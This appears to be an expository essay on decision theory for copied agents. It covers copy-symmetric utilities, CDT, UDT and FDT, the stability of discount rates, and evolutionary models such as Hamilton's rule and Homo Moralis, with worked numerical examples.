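| Psychological: she continues wherever her memories and character do | *w*₁ + *w*₂ | Both give |
| Bodily: she continues in the same body | *w*₁ | Room 1 takes, room 2 gives |
| Closest continuer: she continues as whoever is closest to her, with the body breaking ties | *w*₁ | Room 1 takes, room 2 gives |
| Non-branching: she continues only if she has one successor | 0 | Nothing in particular |

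Whether these values are stable depends on how her successors inherit them. If both successors value *w*₁, they agree. If each applies the bodily theory to herself, the woman in room 2 values her own new body and takes. The ancestor hoped for 3 units in room 1 but gets 1, so she would give up as much as 2 units to bind the woman in room 2, whose welfare doesn't matter to her.

A utility function can also express patterns of concern that a theory of identity can't. Armstrong used a standard puzzle about a student who is fined for overdue library books. She later becomes a lawyer who remembers the fine, and then an old woman who remembers her legal career but not her youth. If memory determines identity, the student is the lawyer and the lawyer is the old woman, but the student is not the old woman, which is a contradiction. The student can value all three without contradiction, even if the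 old woman values only herself and the lawyer. Armstrong called such values inelegant but not ridiculous. Forward-selfish values are similarly lopsided.

He also suggested giving partial credit to people who are nearly copies. Suppose each copy counts its own welfare fully and the other's with a weight of 0.8ᵗ, where *t* is the number of years since the split. If a giver loses 1 and the other copy gains 2, the giver values that gain at 2 × 0.8ᵗ, which is 1.02 after three years and 0.82 after four. The copies still give after three years but take after four. If the other copy gained 10 instead of 2, they would still give after ten years.

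An ancestor who cares equally about both copies wants the gifts to continue, so this gradual narrowing only postpones the conflict. She can prevent the conflict by weighting each copy by its resemblance to her on the night of the copying, because both copies then use the same weights. Suppose that after some years the weight is 0.9 for the copy in room 1 and 0.4 for the copy in room 2, who has changed more. A gift from room 2 subtracts 0.4 and adds 1.8, but a gift from room 1 subtracts 0.9 and adds only 0.8. Both copies therefore agree that the one who has changed more should give and the other should take.

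### Choosing the weights before observing anything

*Two agents can have the same source code* (Skalse, 2018) observes that two copies of a program designed to gain resources will push a shared environment in different directions, and in that sense optimise different utility functions. A commenter argued that a very smart agent would prevent this conflict at startup. Before observing anything, it would adopt a weighted sum of all its possible copies' selfish utilities, weighting each by its prior probability of being that copy.

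In the two rooms, this gives ½*w*₁ + ½*w*₂, which ranks outcomes the same way as copy-symmetric utility. A CDT agent with this utility function therefore chooses to give in both games, as a UDT agent does. The UDT agent goes back to the prior each time it evaluates a policy, whereas the CDT agent's values already include the prior's weights.

The prior determines whether the weighted sum amounts to adding or averaging. Suppose the machine makes one copy if a fair coin lands heads and three if it lands tails. A prior that splits the probability of tails equally among its three copies gives the single heads copy a weight of ½ and each tails copy 1/6, which amounts to averaging. A prior that treats all four possible copies as equally likely gives each a weight of ¼, which leads to the same choices as adding.

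Skalse replied that any agents with different preferences have reason to cooperate if enforcing cooperation takes fewer resources than conflict. By the same argument, two very intelligent agents would seldom have different utility functions. The commenter answered that copies reason identically before they observe anything, so they don't need to bargain. This is a good answer for duplicates, but it doesn't extend to agents with different programs.

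Chris van Merwijk raised practical objections in the same discussion. An agent may have to observe something before it can change its code, for example if it needs an outside device to do so. This delay matters because a copy that has already seen its room number would put all the weight on itself. An agent may also not know that it has copies, or its design may make the change difficult. He noted that two human sociopaths couldn't adopt an average of their utility functions without major changes to their brains. The commenter said he was mostly thinking of idealised UDT agents.

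CDT and UDT can recommend different acts even when the agent chooses the weights in time. They do so in the left–right game if the copies expect each other to press right, and in a version of Newcomb's problem with duplicates. Suppose a perfect predictor leaves 10 units in each room overnight if it foresees that both copies will press a button that costs the presser 1 unit and helps nobody. Under UDT, both press and get 18 units in total. A CDT agent with copy-symmetric utility treats the contents of the rooms as fixed, so it doesn't press, and both copies get nothing. More concern for the other copy wouldn't change this, because pressing the button doesn't benefit the other copy.

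### Different values or a different theory?

Schwarz thinks such cases give little reason to abandon CDT. In *On Functional Decision Theory* he considers why evolution might have favoured agents who cooperate in prisoner's dilemmas and refuse to pay blackmailers, and points out that changing agents' utility functions can also produce this behaviour. Twinky could care about her clone, and a blackmail victim could be so proud that he would rather see them both ruined than pay. For success in a world like ours, Schwarz would design an agent that follows CDT and cares what happens to others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks that situation practically never arises.

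A commenter replied in 2022 that this abandons the distinction between goals and strategies. He compared the standard thought experiments to unit tests, which programmers use to check whether code gives the right output. A problem specifies what the agent wants, and a decision theory passes if it recommends the strategy that scores best. Changing what the agent wants whenever a theory scores badly would leave no standard for comparing theories. Schwarz answered that someone still has to decide what counts as passing, and that he thought functional decision theory failed the tests in his review.

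The commenter's objection is weak in the original two-room case. On the evening before the copying, the ancestor wants to maximise *w*₁ + *w*₂, so giving her successors that utility function preserves her goal. Giving them forward-selfish values would change it.

The objection is stronger in the case of blackmail. Suppose exposure would cost the victim $100,000. There is a 1 per cent chance that the blackmailer will threaten the victim whatever he expects the victim to do. Otherwise, he threatens only if he foresees payment. A policy of refusing costs $1,000 on average, so functional decision theory recommends paying smaller demands and refusing larger ones. A CDT agent does the same if its pride makes refusal worth an extra $99,000. But if the chance of an unconditional threat rises to 10 per cent, the cut-off should rise to $10,000 and the extra value of refusal should fall to $90,000.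 The agent's pride therefore has to change with the facts about blackmailers, as a strategy would.

The left–right game raises the same difficulty for duplicates. The CDT agent already values both copies equally, so if it is sure the other copy will press right, more concern for that copy can't make it press left. It would have to value pressing left in itself at more than the 2 units of total welfare it expects to give up. Two copies with this preference both press left and get 10 units each. But if one copy can only press right because its left button is broken, the other still presses left, and each gets nothing instead of the 1 unit it would have got if both had pressed right.

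## Which discount rates are stable?

Like the copies in the two rooms, a person's earlier and later selves can disagree, because each means something different by "soon". A discount function is the weight an agent gives a benefit depending on its delay. Armstrong wrote that a selfish utility function is stable if and only if its discount rate is exponential, but he gave no derivation. Economists had proved a version of this claim in the 1950s, under conditions he did not mention.

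### A plan that reverses

Suppose a woman weights a benefit *t* days away by 1/(1 + *t*). She can have 100 units on day 10 or 150 units on day 12. The table shows what each is worth to her as the days pass.

| Day on which she judges | 100 units on day 10 | 150 units on day 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1 | 11.5 |
| 7 | 25 | 25 |
| 8 | 33.3 | 30 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 |

Until day 7 she intends to wait for the 150. After day 7 she would rather have the 100, although she has learned nothing and her circumstances are the same. Economists call weights of this shape hyperbolic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* shows the reversal as two crossing curves and cites experiments in which people and other animals make this switch as the smaller reward gets close.

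On day 0, the woman would give up as much as 2.4 units that day to make her later self wait. On day 10, she would give up as much as 50 units to escape the arrangement. She is in the same position as the ancestor who pays an engineer to disconnect the taking buttons and whose copies would pay to reconnect them.

Robert Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, thought that people often bind their future choices. His examples were Christmas savings clubs, which people join despite the poor returns, and his own salary, which he took in twelve monthly payments even though taking it in nine would have earned him more interest. He thought people would bind themselves even more often if they were sure of their future tastes and opportunities.

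### Why the weights must be exponential

Let *D*(*t*) be the weight at delay *t*. On any day the woman compares a smaller benefit *a* at some delay *t* with a larger benefit *b* that comes *k* days after it. She prefers to wait if *b* × *D*(*t* + *k*) is greater than *a* × *D*(*t*), or in other words if

*D*(*t* + *k*) / *D*(*t*) > *a*/*b*.

As the days pass, *t* shrinks while *a*, *b* and *k* stay the same. If the ratio on the left differs between two delays, her preference will reverse for any *a* and *b* whose ratio *a*/*b* lies between the two values. With hyperbolic weights, the ratio for a two-day wait is 11/13 (about 0.85) at a delay of ten days and 1/3 (about 0.33) at no delay. The ratio of 100 to 150 is about 0.67, which lies between them.

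To rule out every such reversal, the ratio must depend on *k* alone. Each extra day must then multiply the weight by the same number, γ, which is called exponential discounting. If the weight at no delay is 1, then *D*(*t*) = γ*ᵗ*. On day 0, a woman who discounts by 0.9 a day values the 150 units at 42.4 and the 100 units at 34.9. On day 10, she values them at 121.5 and 100. The ratio between the two values is the same on both days, so she waits for the 150 units.

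Strotz used calculus to derive the result for a consumer who divides a fixed stock of goods over time and reconsiders the division at every moment. The consumer sticks to the original plan only if the weight given to future utility falls at a constant proportional rate. In Strotz's example, the importance of 1957 relative to 1958 must be the same in 1957 as it was in 1956. Philosophers and social scientists have since drawn a stronger conclusion. Callender (2021) describes a "Standard Model" of discounting, familiar in several disciplines, on which a rational person must discount future utility exponentially.

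The derivation applies the weights to momentary benefits, such as a day's pleasure. Galperti and Strulovici (2013), in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, argue that a forward-looking person should care about her overall well-being in every future period, which includes her concern for later periods. They find that such a person must be time-inconsistent.

This can happen even when the weights on well-being are exponential. Suppose a man's well-being today is today's pleasure plus 0.45 of tomorrow's well-being, plus 0.45² of the next day's, and so on. A unit of pleasure tomorrow has a weight of 0.45. A unit the day after counts for 0.2025 directly and another 0.2025 through tomorrow's well-being, which includes it, so its weight is 0.405. Each later day multiplies the weight by 0.9, so the first day of delay reduces it much more than any other. He takes 100 units today over 150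 tomorrow, because the 150 are worth only 67.5 to him. A day earlier he would have preferred to wait, because the 150 were then worth 60.75 to him and the 100 only 45. If he gave direct weight only to tomorrow's well-being, at 0.9, and later days counted only through it, his weights on pleasure would be exponential and he wouldn't reverse.

### Weights that belong to dates

Strotz saw that a person can have two different reasons for giving a future pleasure a particular weight. Someone might value champagne next 26 September because of how far away the day is, or because it is his birthday. The first weight changes as the day approaches, while the second stays the same whenever he makes the judgement.

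In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) worked out every way weights can be consistent for an artificial agent that acts in discrete steps and may use a different set of weights at each age. The agent's plans are consistent in all environments if and only if, at each age, its weights for all the dates still to come are a constant multiple of its original weights for those dates. Multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change any comparison between rewards. If the multiple differed between two dates, the agent would reverse its preference between some pair of rewards, by the argument about *a*/*b*.

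Exponential weights of delay satisfy this condition, and they are the only ones that do if the agent must apply the same function at each step. But any weights satisfy it if the agent attaches them to dates and keeps them. The woman in the table could fix her hyperbolic weights to the calendar, so that a benefit on day 12 is always multiplied by 1/13. On day 10 she would still compare 9.1 with 11.5, and she would wait.

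So Armstrong's "no other" is correct for weights that depend only on delay but wrong for weights in general. This affects what an unstable agent would turn itself into. If the woman could rewrite her later selves' values on day 0, she would give them the weights she has that day, fixed to the dates, and would have no reason to make them exponential discounters. Dai's narrowing agent does the same with people, preserving whatever it cares about at the moment it rewrites itself.

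A fixed lifetime is the simplest example of such weights. The agent counts every reward equally up to a certain date and ignores later rewards. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) gives both its CDT and EDT agents a fixed lifetime to keep their plans consistent, so the problem of discounting arises under both theories and has the same solution.

An agent with a constant horizon, which always looks the same number of steps ahead, can do very badly. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can collect a reward once, and the reward grows with each step it waits: ½ at the first step, ⅔ at the second, ¾ at the third. The agent considers only the current step and the next. At the first step it decides to wait for ⅔, at the second it decides to wait for ¾, and it keeps waiting forever and gets nothing. An exponential discounter with a weight of 0.9 per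 step collects ¾ at the third step. Game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead also have a constant horizon, but Lattimore and Hutter note that serious trouble seems rare in practice, presumably because few games reward such waiting.

The agent with the short horizon does better if it knows that its later selves will also look only two steps ahead, because it can then treat them as other players in a game. In one solution, the selves at even-numbered steps collect and those at odd-numbered steps wait. The second self then collects ⅔, because it expects the third to wait and cannot see as far as the fourth. In another solution the roles are reversed, and the first self collects ½. Lattimore and Hutter see the existence of more than one solution as another reason to choose consistent weights. They also prove that small departures from consistency do little harm. An agent's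 regret over its own future choices can't exceed a bound that shrinks with the differences between its weights at successive ages, so rounding errors in an exponential function will not make it wait forever.

### Exponential discounting is not enough

An agent can discount exponentially at every moment and still be inconsistent over time. Suppose a man discounts by a factor of 0.9 a day on day 0 and by a factor of 0.8 a day on day 10. On day 0 he prefers 150 units on day 12 to 100 on day 10. On day 10 the 150 units are worth 96 to him, so he takes the 100.

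Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three properties that the argument for exponential discounting tends to run together:

- Preferences are stationary if, judged on a single day, the choice between two payments depends only on their sizes and the gap between them. Moving both payments further away makes no difference.
- They are time invariant if the person judges payments by their delays in the same way on every day.
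- They are time consistent if the ranking of two payments on fixed dates doesn't change with the day on which the person judges them.

Halevy shows that any two of stationarity, invariance and consistency imply the third. For example, if preferences are invariant, an agent will rank two payments a week from now as it would rank them today if both were a week closer. If preferences are also stationary, moving both payments a week closer doesn't change the ranking. The agent's later ranking therefore agrees with its earlier one, so its preferences are consistent.

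| Weights | Stationary | Time invariant | Time consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential in delay, with a constant rate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hyperbolic in delay | No | Yes | No |
| Hyperbolic in calendar date | No | No | Yes |
| Exponential in delay, with a rate that changes from day to day | Yes | No | No |

Only time consistency matters for Armstrong's purposes, because a time-consistent person does not want to change what her later selves will choose. Schwarz makes a related point with an example in which a person's preferences about having wine on day 10 violate stationarity, but she and her future self agree about whether wine that day would be better than no wine. Schwarz thinks time consistency has some intuitive appeal and stationarity has none.

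Halevy also tested how often the properties go together. Students at the University of British Columbia chose between $100 at once and a slightly different amount a week later, and then between $100 in four weeks and a different amount in five. Four weeks later they faced the second choice again, now with the $100 available immediately. Of the 117 students in the main analysis, 56 were time consistent, but 15 of these had preferences that were not stationary. Of the 61 who were inconsistent, 25 had stationary preferences. Using only the first day's answers, an experimenter would have mistaken these 25 for exponential discounters and expected the 15 to change their minds later.

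The experiment doesn't show that so many students had unstable values. The rewards were money, and a student who is short of cash in the fourth week has a good reason to want $100 at once. Halevy found some support for this explanation, since only four of the 25 students who chose every immediate payment on one of the lists were time invariant.

### Impatience that comes from uncertainty

A person may also seem to discount hyperbolically when she is only allowing for risk. Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, describe a blackbird that waits by a bush for the raspberries to ripen. A flock of crows may arrive first and eat them all. If the hazard rate, the crows' chance of arriving at each moment, is constant, the probability that the berries survive falls exponentially with time. A bird that values calories equally whenever it gets them should therefore discount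 the berries exponentially.

Now suppose that the hazard rate is constant but the bird doesn't know what it is. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, showed that the right weights may then be hyperbolic. If the bird's probabilities for the hazard rate λ follow an exponential distribution with mean *k*, the chance that the berries survive to time *t* is

∫ (1/*k*) e^(−λ/*k*) e^(−λ*t*) dλ = 1/(1 + *kt*).

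High hazard rates dominate at short delays. Berries that survive for long probably face a low rate, so further delay adds less risk. With *k* equal to 1 per day, the resulting weights are exactly those of the woman in the first table. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* describes Sozou's hypothesis in psychological terms. Under this hypothesis, the estimated probability of getting the reward decays hyperbolically, and a dislike of waiting plays no part.

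Yet an agent of this kind doesn't reverse its plans. Suppose one unknown hazard threatens both the 100 units and the 150. On day 0 they are worth 9.1 and 11.5. If neither has disappeared by day 10, the agent has learned that the hazard is probably low. The chance of surviving two more days is now 11/13, so the 150 are worth 126.9, while the immediate reward is worth 100. On both days, the larger reward is worth 1.27 times as much as the smaller one. In effect, the agent attaches its weights to dates, and learning multiplies them all by the same constant, as Lattimore and Hutter's condition requires.

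If someone offers the agent a new pair of rewards on day 10, with a new unknown hazard, the agent will apply the original weights and take the smaller reward at once. Dasgupta and Maskin note that people use the term "hyperbolic discounting" both for this contrast between separate decisions and for a change of mind within a single decision. Sozou's model explains only the contrast between decisions, so it can't explain why someone who planned in January to save for Christmas spends the money in summer. Dasgupta and Maskin think that a saver in Sozou's model should become more resolved to wait as time passes.

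Their own model does produce a change of mind, because it makes the date of the reward uncertain. Suppose the raspberries are worth 100 units and are due on day 10, while the blackberries are worth 150 and are due on day 20. Each fruit has a 4 per cent chance of ripening on any day before it is due, and the crows arrive at a rate of 0.1 a day. The model treats time as continuous, which makes the blackberries worth 55.9 units on day 0 and the raspberries 47.4. If neither has ripened by day 9, the blackberries are worth 78.1 and the raspberries 90.8. The blackberries were attractive largely because they might ripen early, and nine of the days on which they could have done so have passed. A bird that switches bushes is responding to relevant new information, and it gains by switching.

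Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that evolution gave animals urges that suit typical situations, in which timing is uncertain. When an experimenter fixes the reward dates in advance, the passing days carry no information, but the animal may still feel the same urge to switch. The reversal is then a real inconsistency, and they cite an experiment in which pigeons learned to commit themselves in advance to the larger, later reward.

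An observer therefore can't tell whether an agent is unstable just from seeing it change its mind. The observer also has to know what the agent learned in between and whether it would have approved of the change beforehand.

### No exponential rate is better than another

Every constant rate satisfies self-endorsement. A woman who discounts by 0.9 a day waits for the 150 units and one who discounts by 0.8 takes the 100, but neither wants her later selves to use the other's rate. By the second woman's weights, a more patient successor would give up 100 units for something worth 96. An agent that doesn't discount at all is also consistent, provided that its total future reward is finite, and so is one that gives later benefits more weight than earlier ones. Armstrong's person who cares nothing about her future selves satisfies self-endorsement too.

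Judging discount rates by their own criteria, as Armstrong proposed, can therefore rule out hyperbolic discounting that always measures delays from the current moment. It gives no reason to prefer 1 per cent a year to 50 per cent, so an agent that uses this test still has to get its rate from somewhere else.

### Natural selection does favour particular rates

Natural selection can favour one discount rate over another because animals with different rates can leave different numbers of descendants. Suppose an animal can either have one offspring now or wait ten years and have 1.5 on average. If every lineage in the population grows by 2 per cent a year, the one early offspring will have become 1.22 descendants after ten years, so animals that wait leave more. If lineages grow by 5 per cent a year, it will have become 1.63, so animals that don't wait leave more.

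The weight that selection favours therefore falls each year by the population's growth rate, and it falls further because the animal may die before the later opportunity. With 2 per cent growth and a 1 per cent annual risk of death, the weight for each year of delay is 0.99/1.02, or about 0.97. If the population shrinks fast enough, the weight can exceed 1, and selection then favours animals that wait.

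These rates are constant only if growth and mortality are. If the risk of death rises with age, selection favours weights that fall slowly across youth and steeply across old age. A 20-year-old and a 60-year-old would then discount the next ten years differently. They could still agree about any trade-off between benefits at 70 and at 80, because the risk of dying between those ages, given survival to 70, is the same for both. In this simple case, selection produces weights that depend on the age at which a benefit arrives, so preferences stay consistent over time even though the discounting isn't exponential.

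Inheritance gives parents another reason to discount benefits they pass to their children. In a sexual species, a child has a one-half probability of carrying a given rare gene of its parent. Suppose a parent can use some food to raise its own reproduction now, or save it to raise its child's reproduction by the same amount in 30 years. Leaving growth and mortality aside, the saved food counts for half as much, which is equivalent to discounting by about 2.3 per cent a year. The anthropologist Alan Rogers used similar reasoning in 1994 to explain a human discount rate of about 2 per cent. The calculation assumes that parent and child can turn food into offspring equally well. A parent past the age of reproduction can no longer do so, and for her the food would count for more if saved for her child.

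If the offspring are full copies, the factor of one half disappears. A copy carries every heritable trait of its ancestor, so a benefit to the copy in 30 years counts as much as the same benefit to the ancestor in 30 years. Only growth and the risk of death still affect the discount rate, and this difference alone should lead selection to make copying agents more patient than agents that reproduce sexually.

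But copying can also make growth much faster. If adult copies can copy themselves again the next day, a lineage with enough resources doubles daily, and one copy today is worth 1,024 copies in ten days. While that lasts, natural selection favours a weight of ½ per day for anything that can be turned into copies. Once the resources run out and the population stops growing, it favours a weight close to 1 for agents that seldom die. The rate it favours for copying agents therefore depends on how full their environment is. If an agent's rate tracked those conditions and the agent had not foreseen them, it would come into conflict with its earlier plans.

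### Exponential discounters in the two rooms

Exponential discounting doesn't stop duplicates from competing. Suppose the buttons in the two rooms pay out after a year, and both copies discount by a factor of 0.9 a year. Taking is then better by 0.9 units instead of 1, whatever the other copy does. No discount rate can reverse the comparison, because both payoffs arrive at the same time and shrink in the same proportion.

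Lattimore and Hutter proved their condition for dates, but the same reasoning applies to people. The ancestor gives the two rooms weights of 1 and 1, while in the morning the copy in room 1 gives them weights of 1 and 0. Neither pair is a multiple of the other, so the ancestor and the copy will disagree about some choices, including the one between the two buttons. Exponential discounting keeps the weights in proportion across days but does not ensure this across rooms. Copy-symmetric utility ensures it only across rooms, so copies who value each other equally but discount hyperbolically will agree with each other each morning and break the plans they made together the day before.

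The rate does matter if the copies play repeatedly. Copies that don't discount can keep giving to each other if the probability of another round, *d*, is at least ½. If each copy multiplies the value of the next round by γ, then γ*d* must be at least ½. With γ at 0.9, *d* must be at least 56 per cent. With γ below 0.5, the copies take even if the game is certain to go on for ever. Two discount rates can therefore be equally stable even though only one of them allows the copies to keep giving.

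### Copies that run at different speeds

Armstrong's post doesn't cover copies that run at different speeds, but a mind running as a program could have them. Suppose one copy runs at normal speed and the other runs ten times faster, and so experiences ten years in each calendar year. Both inherit the ancestor's discount rate of 0.9 per year, and each applies it to the time it experiences. A benefit one calendar year away has a weight of 0.9 for the slow copy and 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, for the fast one.

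The copies will disagree even if they value each other's welfare equally. If they must choose between 100 units in total now and 150 a calendar year from now, the slow copy values the later benefit at 135 and wants to wait, while the fast copy values it at 52 and wants the 100.

Each copy passes the consistency test on its own, even if its speed changes, as long as it knows the schedule of changes in advance. The weight it gives one date relative to another depends only on how much it will experience between them, which is the same from every earlier moment. Two copies disagree only when they have different clocks and use those clocks to discount the same event.

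The ancestor's earlier life gives her no reason to prefer one clock over the other. While she was one person running at one speed, "0.9 per calendar year" and "0.9 per year of experience" led to the same choices. They lead to different choices only after the copying, as adding and averaging do when the number of copies varies.

Suppose the copies try to settle the matter by averaging their weights. *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* (Millner and Heal, 2018) shows that a group sharing a decision can't have stationary preferences unless one member dictates, but it can have time-consistent ones if it gives up time invariance. The two copies' average weights are 0.62 for a benefit one calendar year away, 0.47 at two years and 0.39 at three. These preferences aren't stationary, because the ratio from one year to the next rises from 0.62 to 0.75 and then to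 0.83. It rises because the fast copy's weights shrink faster, so the slow copy's weights make up more of the average. Sozou's uncertain bird also gets its declining rate by averaging several exponential functions.

If the copies recalculate this average every year, they reverse their plans. In the first year they value 150 units two years away at 69.9 and 100 units one year away at 62.4, so they plan to wait for the 150. A year later they value the 150, now one year away, at 93.7, so they take the 100 available immediately. If they instead keep the weights they originally gave to each calendar date, they wait, but this requires the slow copy's view to count for more as time passes. By the end of the first year the slow copy has 72 per cent of the influence over later choices. The fast copy, which has by then lived through ten years of the arrangement, may well want to renegotiate.

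An ancestor could avoid the negotiation by having both copies weight each calendar year at 0.9 times the one before. The fast copy would then weight each year of its own experience at about 0.99 times the one before, which would make it far more patient in its own time than she ever was. If she instead passes on her habit of applying the 0.9 factor to each experienced year, the copies will disagree whenever only one of them would wait for a shared benefit.

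## What does natural selection favour among copies?

Taking is an evolutionarily stable strategy in the two-button game when players are paired at random. But duplicates who wake in neighbouring rooms are paired with each other, and a giver's duplicate is usually another giver, so givers receive most of the gifts. Natural selection can therefore favour giving, even though any single giver would have got 1 unit more by taking.

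### How much assortment giving needs

Suppose again that individuals play once and leave offspring in proportion to their units. Assortment, *r*, measures how much more often than chance they meet their own type. We can treat *r* as the probability that a player's partner is its own copy; otherwise, the partner is drawn at random from the whole population.

If givers are rare, a random partner is almost certainly a taker. A giver then gets 2 units with probability *r* and nothing otherwise, so it averages 2*r*. A taker nearly always meets another taker and gets 1. Givers therefore spread if *r* is above ½. Perfect copies that play only each other have an *r* of 1, so givers get 2 and takers get 1.

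The threshold stays the same as givers become common. If they make up a share *x* of the population, the averages are:

- for a giver, 2*r* + 2(1 − *r*)*x*
- for a taker, 1 + 2(1 − *r*)*x*

Both types gain equally from random meetings with givers, so the difference is always 2*r* − 1. Givers take over completely if *r* is above ½ and die out if it is below ½.

This is a case of a rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton made famous in the 1960s. Help that lowers the helper's payoff by *c* and raises the recipient's by *b* spreads if *rb* > *c*, where *r* is their relatedness. With the buttons, *b* is 2 and *c* is 1. *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and "The Logic of Decision"* (Skyrms 2002) discusses a 1971 example of Hamilton's that has the payoffs of the two buttons with 1 added to each. Hamilton's players are siblings, whose *r* is ½, so giving and taking do equally well. Duplicates have an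 *r* of 1, so the rule becomes *b* > *c*. An ancestor who adds up her successors' welfare wants them to give under the same condition.

The two tests agree only if extra units turn into extra offspring. Suppose each pair's offspring can fill only the two places that the pair leaves behind. Then a pair of givers leaves two descendants, and so does a pair of takers, so selection doesn't favour giving even among perfect copies. The ancestor would still prefer the givers, because they had 4 units of pleasure between them and the takers had only 2.

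### Evidence, causes and Hamilton's rule

In *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (1994), the philosopher Brian Skyrms connected this arithmetic with decision theory. He argued that the right framework for evolution among correlated players is the one in Richard Jeffrey's book *The Logic of Decision*, which is the standard form of evidential decision theory (EDT). A strategy's average fitness is the sum of its payoffs against each kind of partner, each weighted by the probability of meeting that kind given that one plays the strategy. This calculation conditions on the strategy just as EDT conditions on the act. When players meet at random, the weights are the proportions of the types in the population.

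In the 2002 paper, Skyrms derives Hamilton's rule. Let *R* be the probability that a giver's partner gives, minus the probability that a taker's partner gives. Giving has the higher fitness if *R* times the benefit is greater than the cost. A selfish follower of EDT applies the same test in the two rooms, and gives if its giving raises by more than ½ the probability that the other copy gives. The follower of EDT uses its beliefs for these probabilities, whereas natural selection depends on how often givers and takers actually meet givers, so the players don't need to believe anything.

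Hamilton also suggested a shortcut, which is to add to each player's payoff the partner's payoff multiplied by their relatedness. Skyrms shows that this can go wrong with clones. Suppose a defector gets 2 against another defector and 7 against a cooperator, while a cooperator gets 1 against a defector and 3 against another cooperator. Adding the clone's payoff in full gives these totals:

| | Other defects | Other cooperates |
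|---|---|---|
| **Defect** | 4 | 8 |
| **Cooperate** | 8 | 6 |

Cooperators take over because clones always meet their own type, which gives cooperators 3 each and defectors 2 each. Judging by the totals, each type would do better when the other is common, and selection would preserve a mixture of the two, but this could only happen if the types met each other.

Copies with copy-symmetric utility that followed causal decision theory (CDT) would compare the totals in the table. A copy that expected the other to cooperate would defect, because the total would then be 8 instead of 6. Equal concern for copies can therefore lead to behaviour that selection would not favour if each lineage had to stick to one act. If lineages can randomise, equal concern again leads to behaviour that selection favours. A lineage whose members each cooperate with probability 2/3, independently of one another, averages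 3.33 units and outgrows the cooperators, because two clones that act differently get 8 between them.

Biologists have two ways of counting the effects of help. The direct method counts what an individual receives. Compared with a taker, a giver loses 1 unit and receives 2*R* more units in gifts, so its advantage is 2*R* − 1. The inclusive method counts the effects of an individual's own act, which are a loss of 1 unit for itself and a gain of 2 units for its partner, with the partner's gain weighted by relatedness. Both methods give the same number for the buttons.

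Martens (2019) compares the structure of inclusive fitness with that of CDT in *Hamilton Meets Causal Decision Theory*. He argues that the two methods are mathematically equivalent, but that only the inclusive method separates the causes properly. In the button example, the direct count includes extra gifts from the partner that the giver's act doesn't cause, while the inclusive count includes only effects of the giver's act, some of which fall on someone else. A selfish follower of EDT reasons in the direct way, and a follower of CDT who cares about its relatives reasons in the inclusive way.

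Birch and Okasha (2015), in *Kin Selection and Its Critics*, distinguish three versions of Hamilton's rule: a general one that is always true, an approximate one that assumes weak selection, and a special one that needs other restrictive assumptions. The clones' game shows why a rule with a fixed cost and benefit needs such assumptions. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 against a defector but by 4 against a cooperator, so its cost depends on how common cooperators are. If *r* is 0.6, rare cooperators average 2.2 and defectors average 2, so cooperators spread, but only until they make up a sixth of the population. They take over completely only if *r* is above 0.8. The general version still holds in such cases because it measures cost and benefit statistically in the current population, so both can change as the population does.

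### Which preferences survive?

Selection may act on what individuals want instead of directly on what they do. In *Homo Moralis*, the economists Alger and Weibull (2013) consider people who rationally pursue their own preferences but cannot see anyone else's. Their reproductive success depends on their material payoffs. Alger and Weibull prove that one kind of preference stands out as evolutionarily stable, a weighted mixture of selfishness and a form of morality.

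Write π(*x*, *y*) for the payoff to someone who does *x* when the other does *y*. The person maximises

(1 − *k*) π(*x*, *y*) + *k* π(*x*, *x*).

The second term is the payoff she would get if the other person acted as she does. Alger and Weibull show that the weight *k* equals the assortment in the stable mixture. The table applies this to the two buttons, where *p* is the probability that the other person gives.

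| Assortment | Value of giving | Value of taking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2*p* | 1 + 2*p* | Takes |
| ½ | 1 + *p* | 1 + *p* | Either |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | Gives |

With no assortment, the stable type is *homo oeconomicus*, who cares only about her own payoff. With complete assortment, it is *homo kantiensis*, who does what would be right if everyone did the same.

The formula is also the payoff that a selfish person would expect if she thought her partner would copy her act with probability *k* and act independently with probability 1 − *k*. A selfish follower of EDT with that belief therefore makes the same choices as a follower of CDT with the moral preference and no such belief, and selection could produce either type of agent.

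This morality differs from concern for the other person's welfare. In the left–right game, copies that follow CDT and value each other equally can both keep pressing right and get 1 unit each instead of 10. *Homo kantiensis* presses left whatever she expects the other to do, because 10 is more than 1. Even someone who is sure that the other will press right presses left if *k* is above 0.1. Selection favours the same choice, since rare left-pressers average 10*r* in a population where everyone else gets 1.

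### A contest between decision theories

Agents in Alger and Weibull's model cannot read one another, but agents that can do so even partly can reserve their help for partners who will return it. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, by Noah Topper, tests this in simulations. An agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs on the same input.

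The main simulation has 10,000 agents, divided equally into FDT agents, unconditional cooperators and defectors who stand in for CDT. In each generation the program pairs them at random 100 times to play a prisoner's dilemma. It then copies 1 per cent of them, removes 1 per cent and assigns a random type to another 0.1 per cent. High scorers are more likely to be copied, and low scorers are more likely to be removed. Mutual cooperation gives each agent 7 points and mutual defection gives each 4, while a lone defector gets 10 and a lone cooperator 1. These are the payoffs of the two buttons, tripled and with 1 added.

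Before choosing, each agent gets a signal that identifies its opponent's type correctly 90 per cent of the time. FDT agents cooperate only when the signal indicates another FDT agent. In the first generation they expect 6.8 units a round, compared with 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators, and they come to dominate the population.

Topper then varied the signal's accuracy in runs of 2,000 generations. At 60 per cent or less, FDT agents always defected and spread no faster than the defectors. At about 65 per cent they could win. The threshold of ½ explains the difference. Suppose the cooperators have died out and the other two types are equally common. When an FDT agent gets the encouraging signal, the probability that its opponent is an FDT agent who got the same signal is 45 per cent if the signal is 60 per cent accurate, which is below the threshold, and 51 per cent if it is 65 per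 cent accurate, which is just above it.

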